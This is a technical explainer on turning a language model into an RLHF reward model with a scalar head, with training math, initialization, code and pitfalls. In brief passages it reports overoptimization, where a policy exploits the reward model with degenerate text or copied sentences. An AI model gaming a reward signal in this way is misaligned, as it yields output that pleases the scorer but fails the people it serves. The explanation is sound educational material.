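# Building a reward model from a language model by replacing the unembedding layer with a scalar head

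## What a reward model does and what it is made from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Responses that people like better should get higher scores. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which a language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm trains the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one component of "post-training", alongside fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

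Reward models exist because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an early OpenAI project on language, used at most 60,000 human labels for a task but trained the policy on two million generated texts. People judged a small sample, and a network learned to predict their judgements and then scored everything the policy wrote.

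For text, the network is usually itself a language model with a new output layer.

### From text to logits

A tokenizer cuts a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" and a response such as "Paris" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's index in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary also has a few special tokens, including an end-of-sequence (EOS) token that marks where a response stops. The prompt, response and EOS token together form one sequence of indices.

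That sequence enters a decoder-only transformer, the architecture of the GPT models. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives complete pseudocode for it. An embedding matrix turns each index into a vector of d numbers, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a d of 1,280, and 36 layers.

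Each layer uses attention to move information between positions. It computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for every position in its context. The inner product of the query with each key determines that position's weight, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. In a decoder, a mask limits position t to information from positions 1 to t, so information can flow from the question to "Paris" but not the reverse. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately.

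The body of the transformer, which many papers call the backbone, is everything except the output layer. At every position, it produces a hidden state, which is a vector of d numbers. Because of the causal mask, only the hidden state at the last token can depend on the entire prompt and response, so most reward models compute their score from it.

In an ordinary language model, the hidden state then passes to the unembedding layer, also called the language-model head. This layer is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by a hidden state gives one number per token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. At the end of the question about France, a competent model gives "Paris" a high probability. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the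 network again.

None of those 50,257 numbers is a grade for the response. Multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens gives a single number, but it measures how likely the text is, which is different from how good it is, and it tends to shrink as the response gets longer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that next-token training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. This training also pushes the model to imitate all the human text in its training set, including the poor text.

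In the standard design, developers replace a language model's unembedding layer with a scalar head, a small linear layer that turns one hidden state into one number. They then train the head and the rest of the model together on human preferences. Some reward models instead keep the unembedding layer and derive the reward from log-probabilities or a written verdict.

### The three training stages

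The three-stage recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a pretrained model learns to imitate example responses. For InstructGPT, human labellers wrote responses to about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict those responses token by token. The resulting SFT checkpoint answers questions where the pretrained model would merely continue the text.

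To provide training data for the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with the better one labelled. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. The team removed the unembedding layer from an SFT checkpoint and trained the model to output scalar scores for responses that agreed with the rankings.

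The last stage is reinforcement learning, when the training program calls the reward model. The program draws a prompt (InstructGPT had about 31,000 for this stage, with no human labels), and the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT checkpoint, writes a response. The reward model takes the prompt and the finished response and returns one number. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights. Stiennon and colleagues used the same procedure, with one reward for the whole summary and none at intermediate tokens. PPO also uses a value function, or critic, a network that predicts at each token the reward the whole response will receive.

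The reward model also has uses outside reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a developer generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Ouyang and colleagues also used reward-model scores on validation prompts to choose an SFT checkpoint.

PPO does not maximise the raw score alone, because a policy that strays outside the limited range of text the reward model was trained on can get high scores for bad writing. This failure is called overoptimization. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward and trained a policy with no restraint. The policy continued a sentence about love with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and a second sample for the same sentence began identically.

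The usual restraint is a KL penalty. In the notation of Stiennon and colleagues, the full reward for response y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the response, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT checkpoint gives it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting away. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model they started from as the reference. At that price, a summary that the policy has made e¹⁰ times more likely loses 0.3 points of reward.

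Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty does not correct errors the reward model already makes on ordinary text.

### What a score difference means

People who compare two responses often disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts the probability of a preference, and the formula for that probability goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i greater than zero, and

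P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book, writes each strength as p = eʳ, so that the score r can be any real number, positive or negative. Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator then gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function. Solving for the difference gives r_i − r_j = log [P / (1 − P)], which is the log-odds that a person prefers i. If one response scores 1 point more than another, the odds in its favour are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and the model predicts that a person will prefer it about 73% of the time.

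Training looks for the weights under which the recorded preferences are most probable. That amounts to minimising the average, over all preference pairs, of the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The slope of the loss is also steeper in the second case (0.73 against 0.27), so pairs that the model ranks wrongly change the weights more than pairs it ranks correctly.

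The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 imply the same 73% chance that the first response is preferred as scores of −2 and −3. A single score is meaningful only relative to another. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations.

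The optimal policy also depends on the differences between scores. Ziegler and colleagues give an exact formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward, in which each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the original model times e^(r/β). Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this policy either, but the size of the differences matters greatly. With β = 0.1, which they used for news articles, scoring 1 point higher than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training stops short of this optimum in practice, and in their tests a clear gap remained after two million samples.

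The Bradley–Terry model only approximates how people choose. It implies that their error rate falls toward zero as the gap in quality grows, but people misclick and misread at some constant rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people for scores directly, which would have avoided the formula, but they gave it up. Two good labellers often used the 1-to-10 scale differently, and the ratings drifted as the policy's output changed.

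### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Before the method was applied to language, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned a reward from these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, with its scores summed over each clip. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to gather. The reward networks were small and trained from scratch. Those for the robots had two layers of 64 units, and those for Atari had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, followed by a scalar output.

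A reward model for text needs a different starting point, because it has to process language well enough to judge a summary. Ziegler and colleagues gave this reason for building theirs from the policy's own language model. They describe the reward as "a random linear function of the final embedding output" of that model. That is, the body keeps its pretrained weights, and a new linear layer with random weights maps its final hidden state to a number. They credit the approach to the 2018 paper that introduced the first GPT, which fine-tuned a pretrained language model for classification. Their loss differed slightly from the one above. Labellers chose the best of four texts, so the loss used a softmax over four scores, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two texts.

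Their results were mixed. With 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained policy's descriptive prose to the original model's 86% of the time. On summarisation, with 60,000 labels, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers also suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model is fitted to the choices labellers make, which may differ from the ones its designers intended.

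Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation in 2020 with larger models, closer supervision of labellers and a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. They started their reward model from a supervised summarisation model and added "a randomly initialized linear head that outputs a scalar value". People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

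In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to general instructions with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They say the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values at large. They also describe removing the "final unembedding layer" to make the reward model, wording that does not appear in either of the two earlier language papers' descriptions of the reward layer.

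The design has changed little since. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a reward model as a transformer with a linear transformation that maps its representation of the prompt and response to a scalar. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) starts from an SFT model and replaces "the unembedding layers with a projection layer". *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) defines the reward as the hidden state at the end token multiplied by a d × 1 matrix.

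## Removing the unembedding layer and attaching a scalar head

Turning a language model into a reward model changes only the last layer. The steps are:

1. Load the checkpoint, usually an SFT model.
2. Discard the unembedding layer, a V × d matrix, where V is the size of the vocabulary.
3. Keep everything below it, including the final normalization layer.
4. Create a vector w of d new weights and, optionally, one more number b, the bias.
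5. Run a prompt and response through the body, take the hidden state h at the end of the response, and compute the score r = w · h + b.

The dot product w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Each logit is computed the same way, with a row of the unembedding matrix in place of w, so a scalar head is an unembedding layer for a vocabulary of one item. Pretraining has already adjusted every row of the old matrix, but w usually starts out random, so the score does not measure quality before reward training.

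In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) attached a linear head to Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and trained the head and body together to score how well a response fits the customs of a particular culture. Some other reward models have heads with extra layers or several outputs.

The normalization layer in step 3 sits between the last transformer layer and the unembedding matrix in GPT-2 and most later decoders. It puts every hidden state on a common scale. In the simpler of the two usual forms, RMSNorm, a vector x becomes

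h_i = g_i x_i / √[(x_1² + … + x_d²) / d]

where g_i is a learned gain for entry i. GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the entries first and adds a learned offset at the end. Doubling every entry of x leaves h essentially unchanged, and if all the gains are 1, the root-mean-square of h is 1 for any text. A developer who threw this layer out with the unembedding matrix would feed the head vectors of unpredictable size, and the scores would grow and shrink with them.

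### Parameter counts and tied embeddings

The 6.7-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues used has a d of 4,096. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, an unembedding matrix of that width has 50,257 × 4,096 = 205,852,672 weights. Replacing it with a scalar head removes those weights and adds 4,097 parameters, or 4,096 without the bias.

Newer models often have larger vocabularies, so they lose more parameters when the unembedding layer is removed. Llama 3.1 8B has the same width but a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its unembedding matrix has 525 million weights. A reward model built from it has about 7.5 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

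Many language models have tied embeddings, which means they use a single V × d matrix both to embed the incoming tokens and to compute the logits. GPT-2 does this by default, according to the *GPT-2* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's open-source Transformers library. Removing the unembedding layer from a tied model doesn't remove any weights, because the reward model still uses the matrix to embed its input. The scalar head adds parameters, so the reward model ends up slightly larger than the original language model.

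Tying is common in small models, where the matrix makes up a large share of the parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768, and its matrix accounts for 38.6 million of roughly 124 million parameters.

With or without weight tying, the reward model has less to compute than the language model. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues with the open Pythia models, padding each training text to 638 tokens. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 would produce about 2.05 billion logits if it computed them at every position in 64 such texts. A scalar head produces at most 40,832 numbers, one per token, and only 64 of them, one per text, serve as scores.

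### The head's starting weights

Stiennon and colleagues write that they drew the head's starting weights from N(0, 1/(d+1)), a normal distribution with mean 0. The second number could be the variance, as statisticians usually write it, or the standard deviation, as in many machine-learning papers.

Stiennon and colleagues give the distribution as N(0, 1/(d+1)). Huang and colleagues read 1/(d+1) as a standard deviation, call it a "minor typo", and give N(0, 1/√(d+1)) as the correct form because OpenAI's code uses that value. If Stiennon and colleagues meant 1/(d+1) as the variance, there is no typo, because the standard deviation is then 1/√(d+1) and the two papers describe the same distribution.

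Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an earlier reproduction, traces the same standard deviation to the code that OpenAI released for the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. That code also sets the bias to 0. *Reward Modeling (RM)*, the Allen Institute for AI's guide to its training code, avoids the ambiguity by giving the expression itself, `std=1 / np.sqrt(model.config.hidden_size + 1)`. The institute used that training code for the reward model of its 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3.

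This choice gives untrained scores a convenient size. Suppose that each entry of w is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation s. For a given hidden state h, the score w · h then has mean 0 and variance

s² (h_1² + … + h_d²).

If h has a root-mean-square of 1, the sum in brackets equals d, so the standard deviation of the score is s√d. With s = 1/√(d+1), this equals √(d/(d+1)), which is 0.9999 for d = 4,096. The table compares this with the standard deviations for other values of s at the same width.

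| Rule for the starting weights | Standard deviation of each weight | Standard deviation of the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1/√(d+1), as in OpenAI's code | 0.0156 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation 1/(d+1), the other reading of Stiennon and colleagues | 0.00024 | 0.016 |
| Variance 1/√(d+1), a misreading of Huang and colleagues | 0.125 | 8.0 |
| Standard deviation 0.02, the Transformers default for GPT-2 | 0.02 | 1.28 |

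Misreading the corrected formula as a variance gives a worse initialization than misreading the original as a standard deviation. The starting scores then vary by 8 points, which implies extreme confidence in random preferences that training has to undo. The Transformers default is close to OpenAI's rule at the widths of most language models, and the two match exactly at d = 2,499.

These figures describe how the score of one response varies across random heads. The loss depends on the gap between the scores that one head gives two responses, and this gap is smaller when their hidden states are alike. If the cosine similarity of the two hidden states is c, OpenAI's rule gives the gap a standard deviation of about √(2(1 − c)). That is 1.41 for unrelated vectors (c = 0) and 0.45 for c = 0.9. At c = 0.9, the average loss starts at about 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.693 from giving every response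 the same score.

Real hidden states do not have a root-mean-square of exactly 1, because pretraining changes the gains in the normalization layer. Hugging Face describes how OpenAI's 2019 code accounted for this. The program generated responses with the original language model, scored them with the untrained reward model, and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. It then multiplied every score by 1/σ and subtracted μ/σ, so that the scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when training began. For example, if the raw scores had a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the program would double each score and subtract 0.8.

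Even with the scale fixed, the random draw of the head's initial weights can affect the results. Stiennon and colleagues found that both this draw and the order of the training data mattered, so they trained their reward models with between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on part of the validation set. They also tried at least seven learning rates. Huang and colleagues ran four seeds at a single learning rate and reported on all of them, including failed runs. Reporting every run gives a better idea of what a developer can expect from one attempt, while picking the best of several seeds produces a better model. A developer who picks the best seed needs fresh data to measure its accuracy, because its lead on the selection data is partly due to luck.

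### How one comparison changes the weights

Call the difference between the two scores in a preference pair Δ. Because the same head scores both responses,

Δ = (w · h_chosen + b) − (w · h_rejected + b) = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

and the bias cancels. The Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(Δ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). By the chain rule, the gradient for the head's weights is

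−(1 − σ(Δ)) (h_chosen − h_rejected).

The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong preference.

The gradient for b contains 1 − 1 in place of the difference between hidden states, so it is always 0. A bias that starts at 0 stays at 0 throughout training, and many implementations leave it out. For example, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, creates the head of its GPT-2 classifier with `bias=False`. A bias is useful only for shifting all the scores by a constant after training.

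A small example with d = 3 shows a full update. Let

w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), h_chosen = (1, 0, 2), h_rejected = (0, 1, 1).

The chosen response scores 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the rejected one scores 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. The difference is Δ = 0.8, so the model assigns the recorded preference a probability of σ(0.8) ≈ 0.690, and the loss is −log 0.690 ≈ 0.371.

The difference between the hidden states is (1, −1, 1), so the gradient is −0.310 × (1, −1, 1) = (−0.310, 0.310, −0.310). Gradient descent moves against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are

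w = (0.531, −0.231, 0.131).

The chosen response now scores 0.793 and the rejected one still scores −0.1, which raises Δ to about 0.893 and lowers the loss to about 0.343. The rejected score stays the same only because the change in w happens to be at right angles to h_rejected.

If the labeller had preferred the other response, Δ would have been −0.8 and the factor 1 − σ(Δ) would have been 0.690. The same step size would have moved Δ by 0.207 instead of 0.093.

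If the developer froze the body and trained only w, this would be logistic regression without an intercept, with the difference between the two hidden states as the input. In the standard design, training also updates the body. The gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen response's hidden state is −(1 − σ(Δ))w, and for the rejected response's hidden state it is (1 − σ(Δ))w. Training therefore pushes the hidden states of chosen responses in the direction of w and those of rejected responses in the opposite direction.

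The score equals the length of the head's weight vector w times the length of the hidden state h times the cosine of the angle between them. Under OpenAI's rule, w starts with a length of about 1. A hidden state with 4,096 entries and a root-mean-square of 1 has a length of 64, so the score is about 64 times the cosine. Increasing the cosine by only about 0.016 therefore raises the score by one point.

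The direction of w also changes little during training when the learning rate is low. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 comparisons in batches of 64, or about 1,450 steps. Their learning rate started at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and followed a cosine schedule. Their optimizer, AdamW, typically moves a weight by no more than the learning rate at each step, so if the rate falls to 0 by the end, a weight can move about 0.0022 in total. In a head for their largest model, where d is 4,096, the weights start at a typical size of 0.0156. Even if each weight kept moving in one direction throughout training, w would turn about 8 degrees from its random starting direction.

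Thousands of small changes to w can still add up to a noticeable change in a score. But the body has to learn to separate good responses from bad ones largely along a randomly chosen direction, which is one plausible reason Stiennon and colleagues saw results vary with the head's initial weights.

If the head's weights started with the much smaller standard deviation of 1/(d+1), they could move as far as their own starting size in about 80 steps at the same learning rate, and the training data would soon determine the head's direction. OpenAI and Huang and colleagues both used the larger starting weights, so we can't tell from their results which would work better.

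### The replacement in code

The Transformers library has a class for this design, although the class is named for classification. In its documentation for release 5.17.0, Hugging Face describes the GPT-2 version as the GPT-2 body with a linear layer on top, applied to the last token. The following code builds an untrained reward model from GPT-2 and computes the loss for one preference pair.

```python
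import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    name, num_labels=1, dtype=torch.float32
)

def score(prompt, response):
    text = prompt + response + tokenizer.eos_token
    inputs = tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt")
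    return model(**inputs).logits[0, 0]

prompt = "What is the capital of France?"
difference = score(prompt, " Paris") - score(prompt, " Lyon")
loss = -F.logsigmoid(difference)
loss.backward()
```

The call to `from_pretrained` carries out the first four steps of the procedure. It loads the body, ignores the language-model head, and creates a randomly initialized linear layer named `score`. The model returns its output as `logits`, although it is a single score. The last line computes gradients for the head and the body, and an optimizer would then update both. The function scores one text at a time, so the texts don't need to be padded to equal length.

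The argument `num_labels=1` is necessary because the class produces two outputs by default. A Hugging Face forum user ran into this default with an example that built a reward model from GPT-2 without setting the argument, as discussed in the thread *Training RewardTrainer*. The reward trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models on preferences and rewards, now sets the value to 1 automatically, according to the library's documentation.

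The code computes the loss outside the model because the class applies a mean-squared-error loss when it has one output and receives labels. This loss trains the score to match a target number, but preference pairs have no target scores. Passing labels would therefore apply the wrong loss without raising an error.

### Saving, loading and precision

A reward model can lose its trained head when someone saves and reloads it. When the Transformers library loads a checkpoint, it matches the stored weights to the model's layers by name. If a developer named the head `reward_head` in custom training code, for instance, the standard class would not find `score.weight` in the checkpoint and would create a new head with random weights.

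The library prints a warning when it initializes a new head. In another forum thread, *Training a pre-trained model and fine-tuning it later*, a user quotes the GPT-2 version, which lists `score.weight` as "newly initialized" and includes advice to train the model before use. This warning is normal when a developer first builds a reward model from a language model, but when loading a finished reward model, it means the trained head is missing. People who have learned to ignore the warning may not notice the problem.

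A random head is hard to detect from the size of its scores, which is reasonable, as the table above shows, but it ranks responses arbitrarily. A head w and its opposite −w are equally likely to be drawn, and they rank every pair in opposite ways, so pairwise accuracy averages exactly 50% over random heads, ignoring ties. A single random head can be well above or below that average, so one mediocre accuracy figure does not rule out a random head. A more reliable test is to score a few fixed texts before saving, reload the model in a new process, and check that the scores match.

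The scalar head can also be lost when a model is fine-tuned with adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 weights for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. The saved file normally contains only these small matrices, since anyone can download the original model again. But the original model has no scalar head, so the trained head is lost if the adapter file doesn't include it.

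Hugging Face warns about this in the guide to PEFT, its library for LoRA and similar methods. The developer has to list the head in a setting called `modules_to_save`, or the next load will create a different random head. According to the Transformers documentation, PEFT also fully trains the layers on this list alongside the adapter. The example there lists `lm_head`, the unembedding layer, which a model loaded with the code above does not have. The TRL documentation gives the correct entry for a reward model as `modules_to_save=["score"]`.

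If the developer doesn't set the scalar head to be trained and saved with the adapter, training can still appear to succeed. The head stays frozen at its random initial values, but the adapter learns to move hidden states along that fixed direction, so accuracy rises. The failure appears only after reloading, when the head is initialized with new random values that the adapter wasn't trained to match.

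Low numerical precision causes a milder fault by rounding close scores to the same value. The bfloat16 format, which many developers use to save memory, stores numbers in 16 bits, with only about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 4 and 8, the numbers it can represent are 0.03125 apart, so scores of 5.00 and 5.01 both become 5.00. This seldom matters for training on preferences, since a score difference of 0.01 means a predicted preference of 50.25%. But it creates false ties when a program picks the best of many similar responses.

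Bfloat16 rounding gets coarser as scores move away from zero. Between 32 and 64, representable values are 0.25 apart, so scores of 39.9 and 40.1 both become 40. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% preference. Adding a large constant to every score doesn't change the formula's result, but it can erase real differences in bfloat16.

Low precision can also stop the head from learning. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.00006 apart. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000003. An update of that size is far less than half the gap, so a weight of about 0.01 would round back to its old value every time. They used mixed-precision training, which normally avoids the problem by doing most calculations in bfloat16 but applying updates to a 32-bit copy of the weights. Stiennon and colleagues also kept their reward models' weights in 32 bits.

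According to the TRL documentation, its reward trainer loads models in 32-bit precision by default, whereas Transformers since version 5 uses the precision in the model's configuration file. A developer who calls Transformers directly on a checkpoint configured for bfloat16 therefore gets a bfloat16 reward model, which is why the code above requests `torch.float32`. If the model is too large to load in 32-bit precision, a developer can keep the body in bfloat16 and compute only the score in higher precision, which vLLM supports through a separate `head_dtype` setting.

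## Heads larger than one linear unit

A linear head scores a response by how far its hidden state lies along one direction, w. Two hidden states that differ only in directions orthogonal to w get the same score. The head can rank responses correctly only if the body places better responses further along w for every kind of prompt.

A single linear unit can fail when the preferred response depends on the prompt. Suppose one entry of the hidden state, a, is +1 for a long response and −1 for a short one, and another, b, is +1 if the prompt calls for detail and −1 if it calls for a quick fact. People prefer long answers to the detailed prompts and short answers to the quick ones, so the better response is the one where a = b. Both responses to a prompt share the same b, so b cancels and the score difference depends only on a and its weight. The unit therefore favours long answers to every prompt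 if that weight is positive, and short answers if it is negative.

Another layer in the head solves the problem. SiLU is an activation function, a nonlinear function that a network applies to each number between layers, and it is defined as SiLU(x) = x σ(x). The score

r = SiLU(a + b) + SiLU(−a − b)

is 1.52 when a and b match and 0 when they differ, so the better response always wins.

The body can also solve this problem by computing the product ab in one of its layers and storing it as another entry of the hidden state. A linear head then only needs a positive weight on that entry. The body of a language model has dozens of nonlinear layers, and reward training can adjust all of them to produce the entries the head needs. A larger head can therefore help most when the developer freezes the body, because the head must then use the hidden states that earlier training produced.

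### Multilayer heads

A two-layer head computes

r = w₂ · SiLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ is a matrix and w₂ is a vector. If d is 4,096 and the middle layer has the same width, W₁ has 16.8 million weights, which is still only about 0.2% of a reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B.

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2025) compared seven heads for a multimodal reward model, which scores responses to prompts that contain images as well as text. Each model used the body of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and was trained on about 200,000 preference pairs. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent on two multimodal benchmarks. The last column gives a stricter measure for MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, where a sample counts as correct only if the model ranks every pair in it correctly.

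| Layers | Activation | VL-Reward Bench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench | MM-RLHF, all pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 71.2 | 87.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | None | 71.7 | 90.0 | 71.7 |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 | 76.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 | 80.4 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 | 73.9 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 | 73.9 |

A two-layer head with SiLU did best on every measure, and Zhang and colleagues used it in their final model. They write that the single linear layer gave the worst results, which is true on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, but the four-layer head did worse on VL-Reward Bench.

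Two linear layers with no activation between them can compute only what one linear layer can, because they are equivalent to a single layer with the weight vector W₁ᵀw₂. Yet this head scored 2.9 points higher than the single layer on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. Splitting the vector into two factors changes the path that gradient descent takes, which might help, but the gap could also be chance. Most of the accuracies reported for this benchmark are whole multiples of 1/170, which suggests that it has 170 comparisons, so 2.9 points would be five comparisons.

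Most of the gain on VL-Reward Bench came from the hallucination category, where accuracy rose from 67.4% with the linear head to 79.7% with the two-layer SiLU head. Accuracy on general questions stayed at 79.1%. Hallucination accuracy fell back to 67.2% with three layers and was 73.2% with five. These swings look more like variation between training runs than an effect of depth. The comparison gives one score per head with no spread over random seeds, and Stiennon and colleagues had found that the seed alone can matter. The results are a good reason to try a two-layer head on a multimodal model, but they do not establish how much it helps.

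### Attention heads

A head that uses attention can compute more than one fixed weighted sum. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) used such a head in a reward model for the questions that peer reviewers ask about research papers. Experts labelled 572 paper-question pairs on three yes-or-no criteria: whether the question shows effort, cites evidence and is grounded in the paper. In the final version, the team kept the body, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, frozen.

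Each criterion has its own head. The head takes a vector of 2,880 numbers, pooled from the hidden states of the last 50 tokens, and cuts it into segments. A small transformer processes the segments like a sequence of tokens, and a learned query combines its outputs into one vector. A linear layer turns that vector into logits for yes and no. The reward is the number of criteria that get a yes, so it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and many questions tie.

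With the same pooling, multilayer heads predicted the experts' labels with a mean accuracy of 65% to 67%, depending on whether the body was frozen or trainable. Transformer heads reached 72% with a frozen body and 73% with a trainable one. If training the body could make up for a smaller head, it should have reduced the transformer heads' advantage, but most of that advantage remained. However, a few hundred labels may be too few to reshape a body of 20 billion parameters. Sharma and colleagues also did not test a single linear layer, which is the standard design, so their results favour a transformer head over a multilayer head but do not show that either is better than a linear one.

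An attention head can also use hidden states from several layers of the body. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, built one to score generated videos, using vision-language models from the InternVL3 series as the body. Let H_1 to H_N be the hidden states at all positions in N chosen layers. The head starts with a learned query vector q_0 and updates it at each layer:

q_i = Attention(query = q_{i−1}, keys and values = H_i)

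A separate learned query attends to the last layer of the body and produces a vector o. The score is then

r = RewardHead(q_N + o).

The idea is that earlier layers may hold visual details that the last layer has lost.

Lian and colleagues compared this head with a linear layer on the last token's hidden state. For judging whether a video was physically plausible and free of deformed subjects, accuracy on videos like those in training was 74.7% with the linear layer and 78.5% with this head. On videos from other generators, it was 78.7% and 80.1%. For judging whether a video matched its prompt, accuracy on other generators' videos was 31.9% with the linear layer and 60.3% with this head.

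Accuracy far below 50% usually results from ties. The linear model's scores had collapsed to a few values, so many pairs tied and counted as errors. But a linear layer that computed its score from a special token added to the input reached 58.4% on the same test. A linear layer can therefore come close to the attention head on this task, so most of the gap must come from something other than the use of a linear layer. The paper also describes its baseline inconsistently, as a linear layer in the experiment and as a multilayer perceptron in its survey of earlier designs.

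These three comparisons cover images, peer review and video, so they are weak evidence about reward models for general text chat, which have different inputs and training data.

### Heads with several outputs

A head can also produce several scores at once, one for each quality that people rated. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a dataset from NVIDIA with 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward models they trained on it have a linear layer with five outputs,

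(r_1, …, r_5) = Wh + b

where W is a 5 × d matrix. Since the data include target numbers, the team could use a mean-squared-error loss over all five attributes.

Reinforcement learning still needs a single number. Wang, Dong and colleagues combined the outputs as

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. Suppose a reward model predicts these ratings for two responses:

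| Attribute | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Goodness | | 6.59 | 6.29 |

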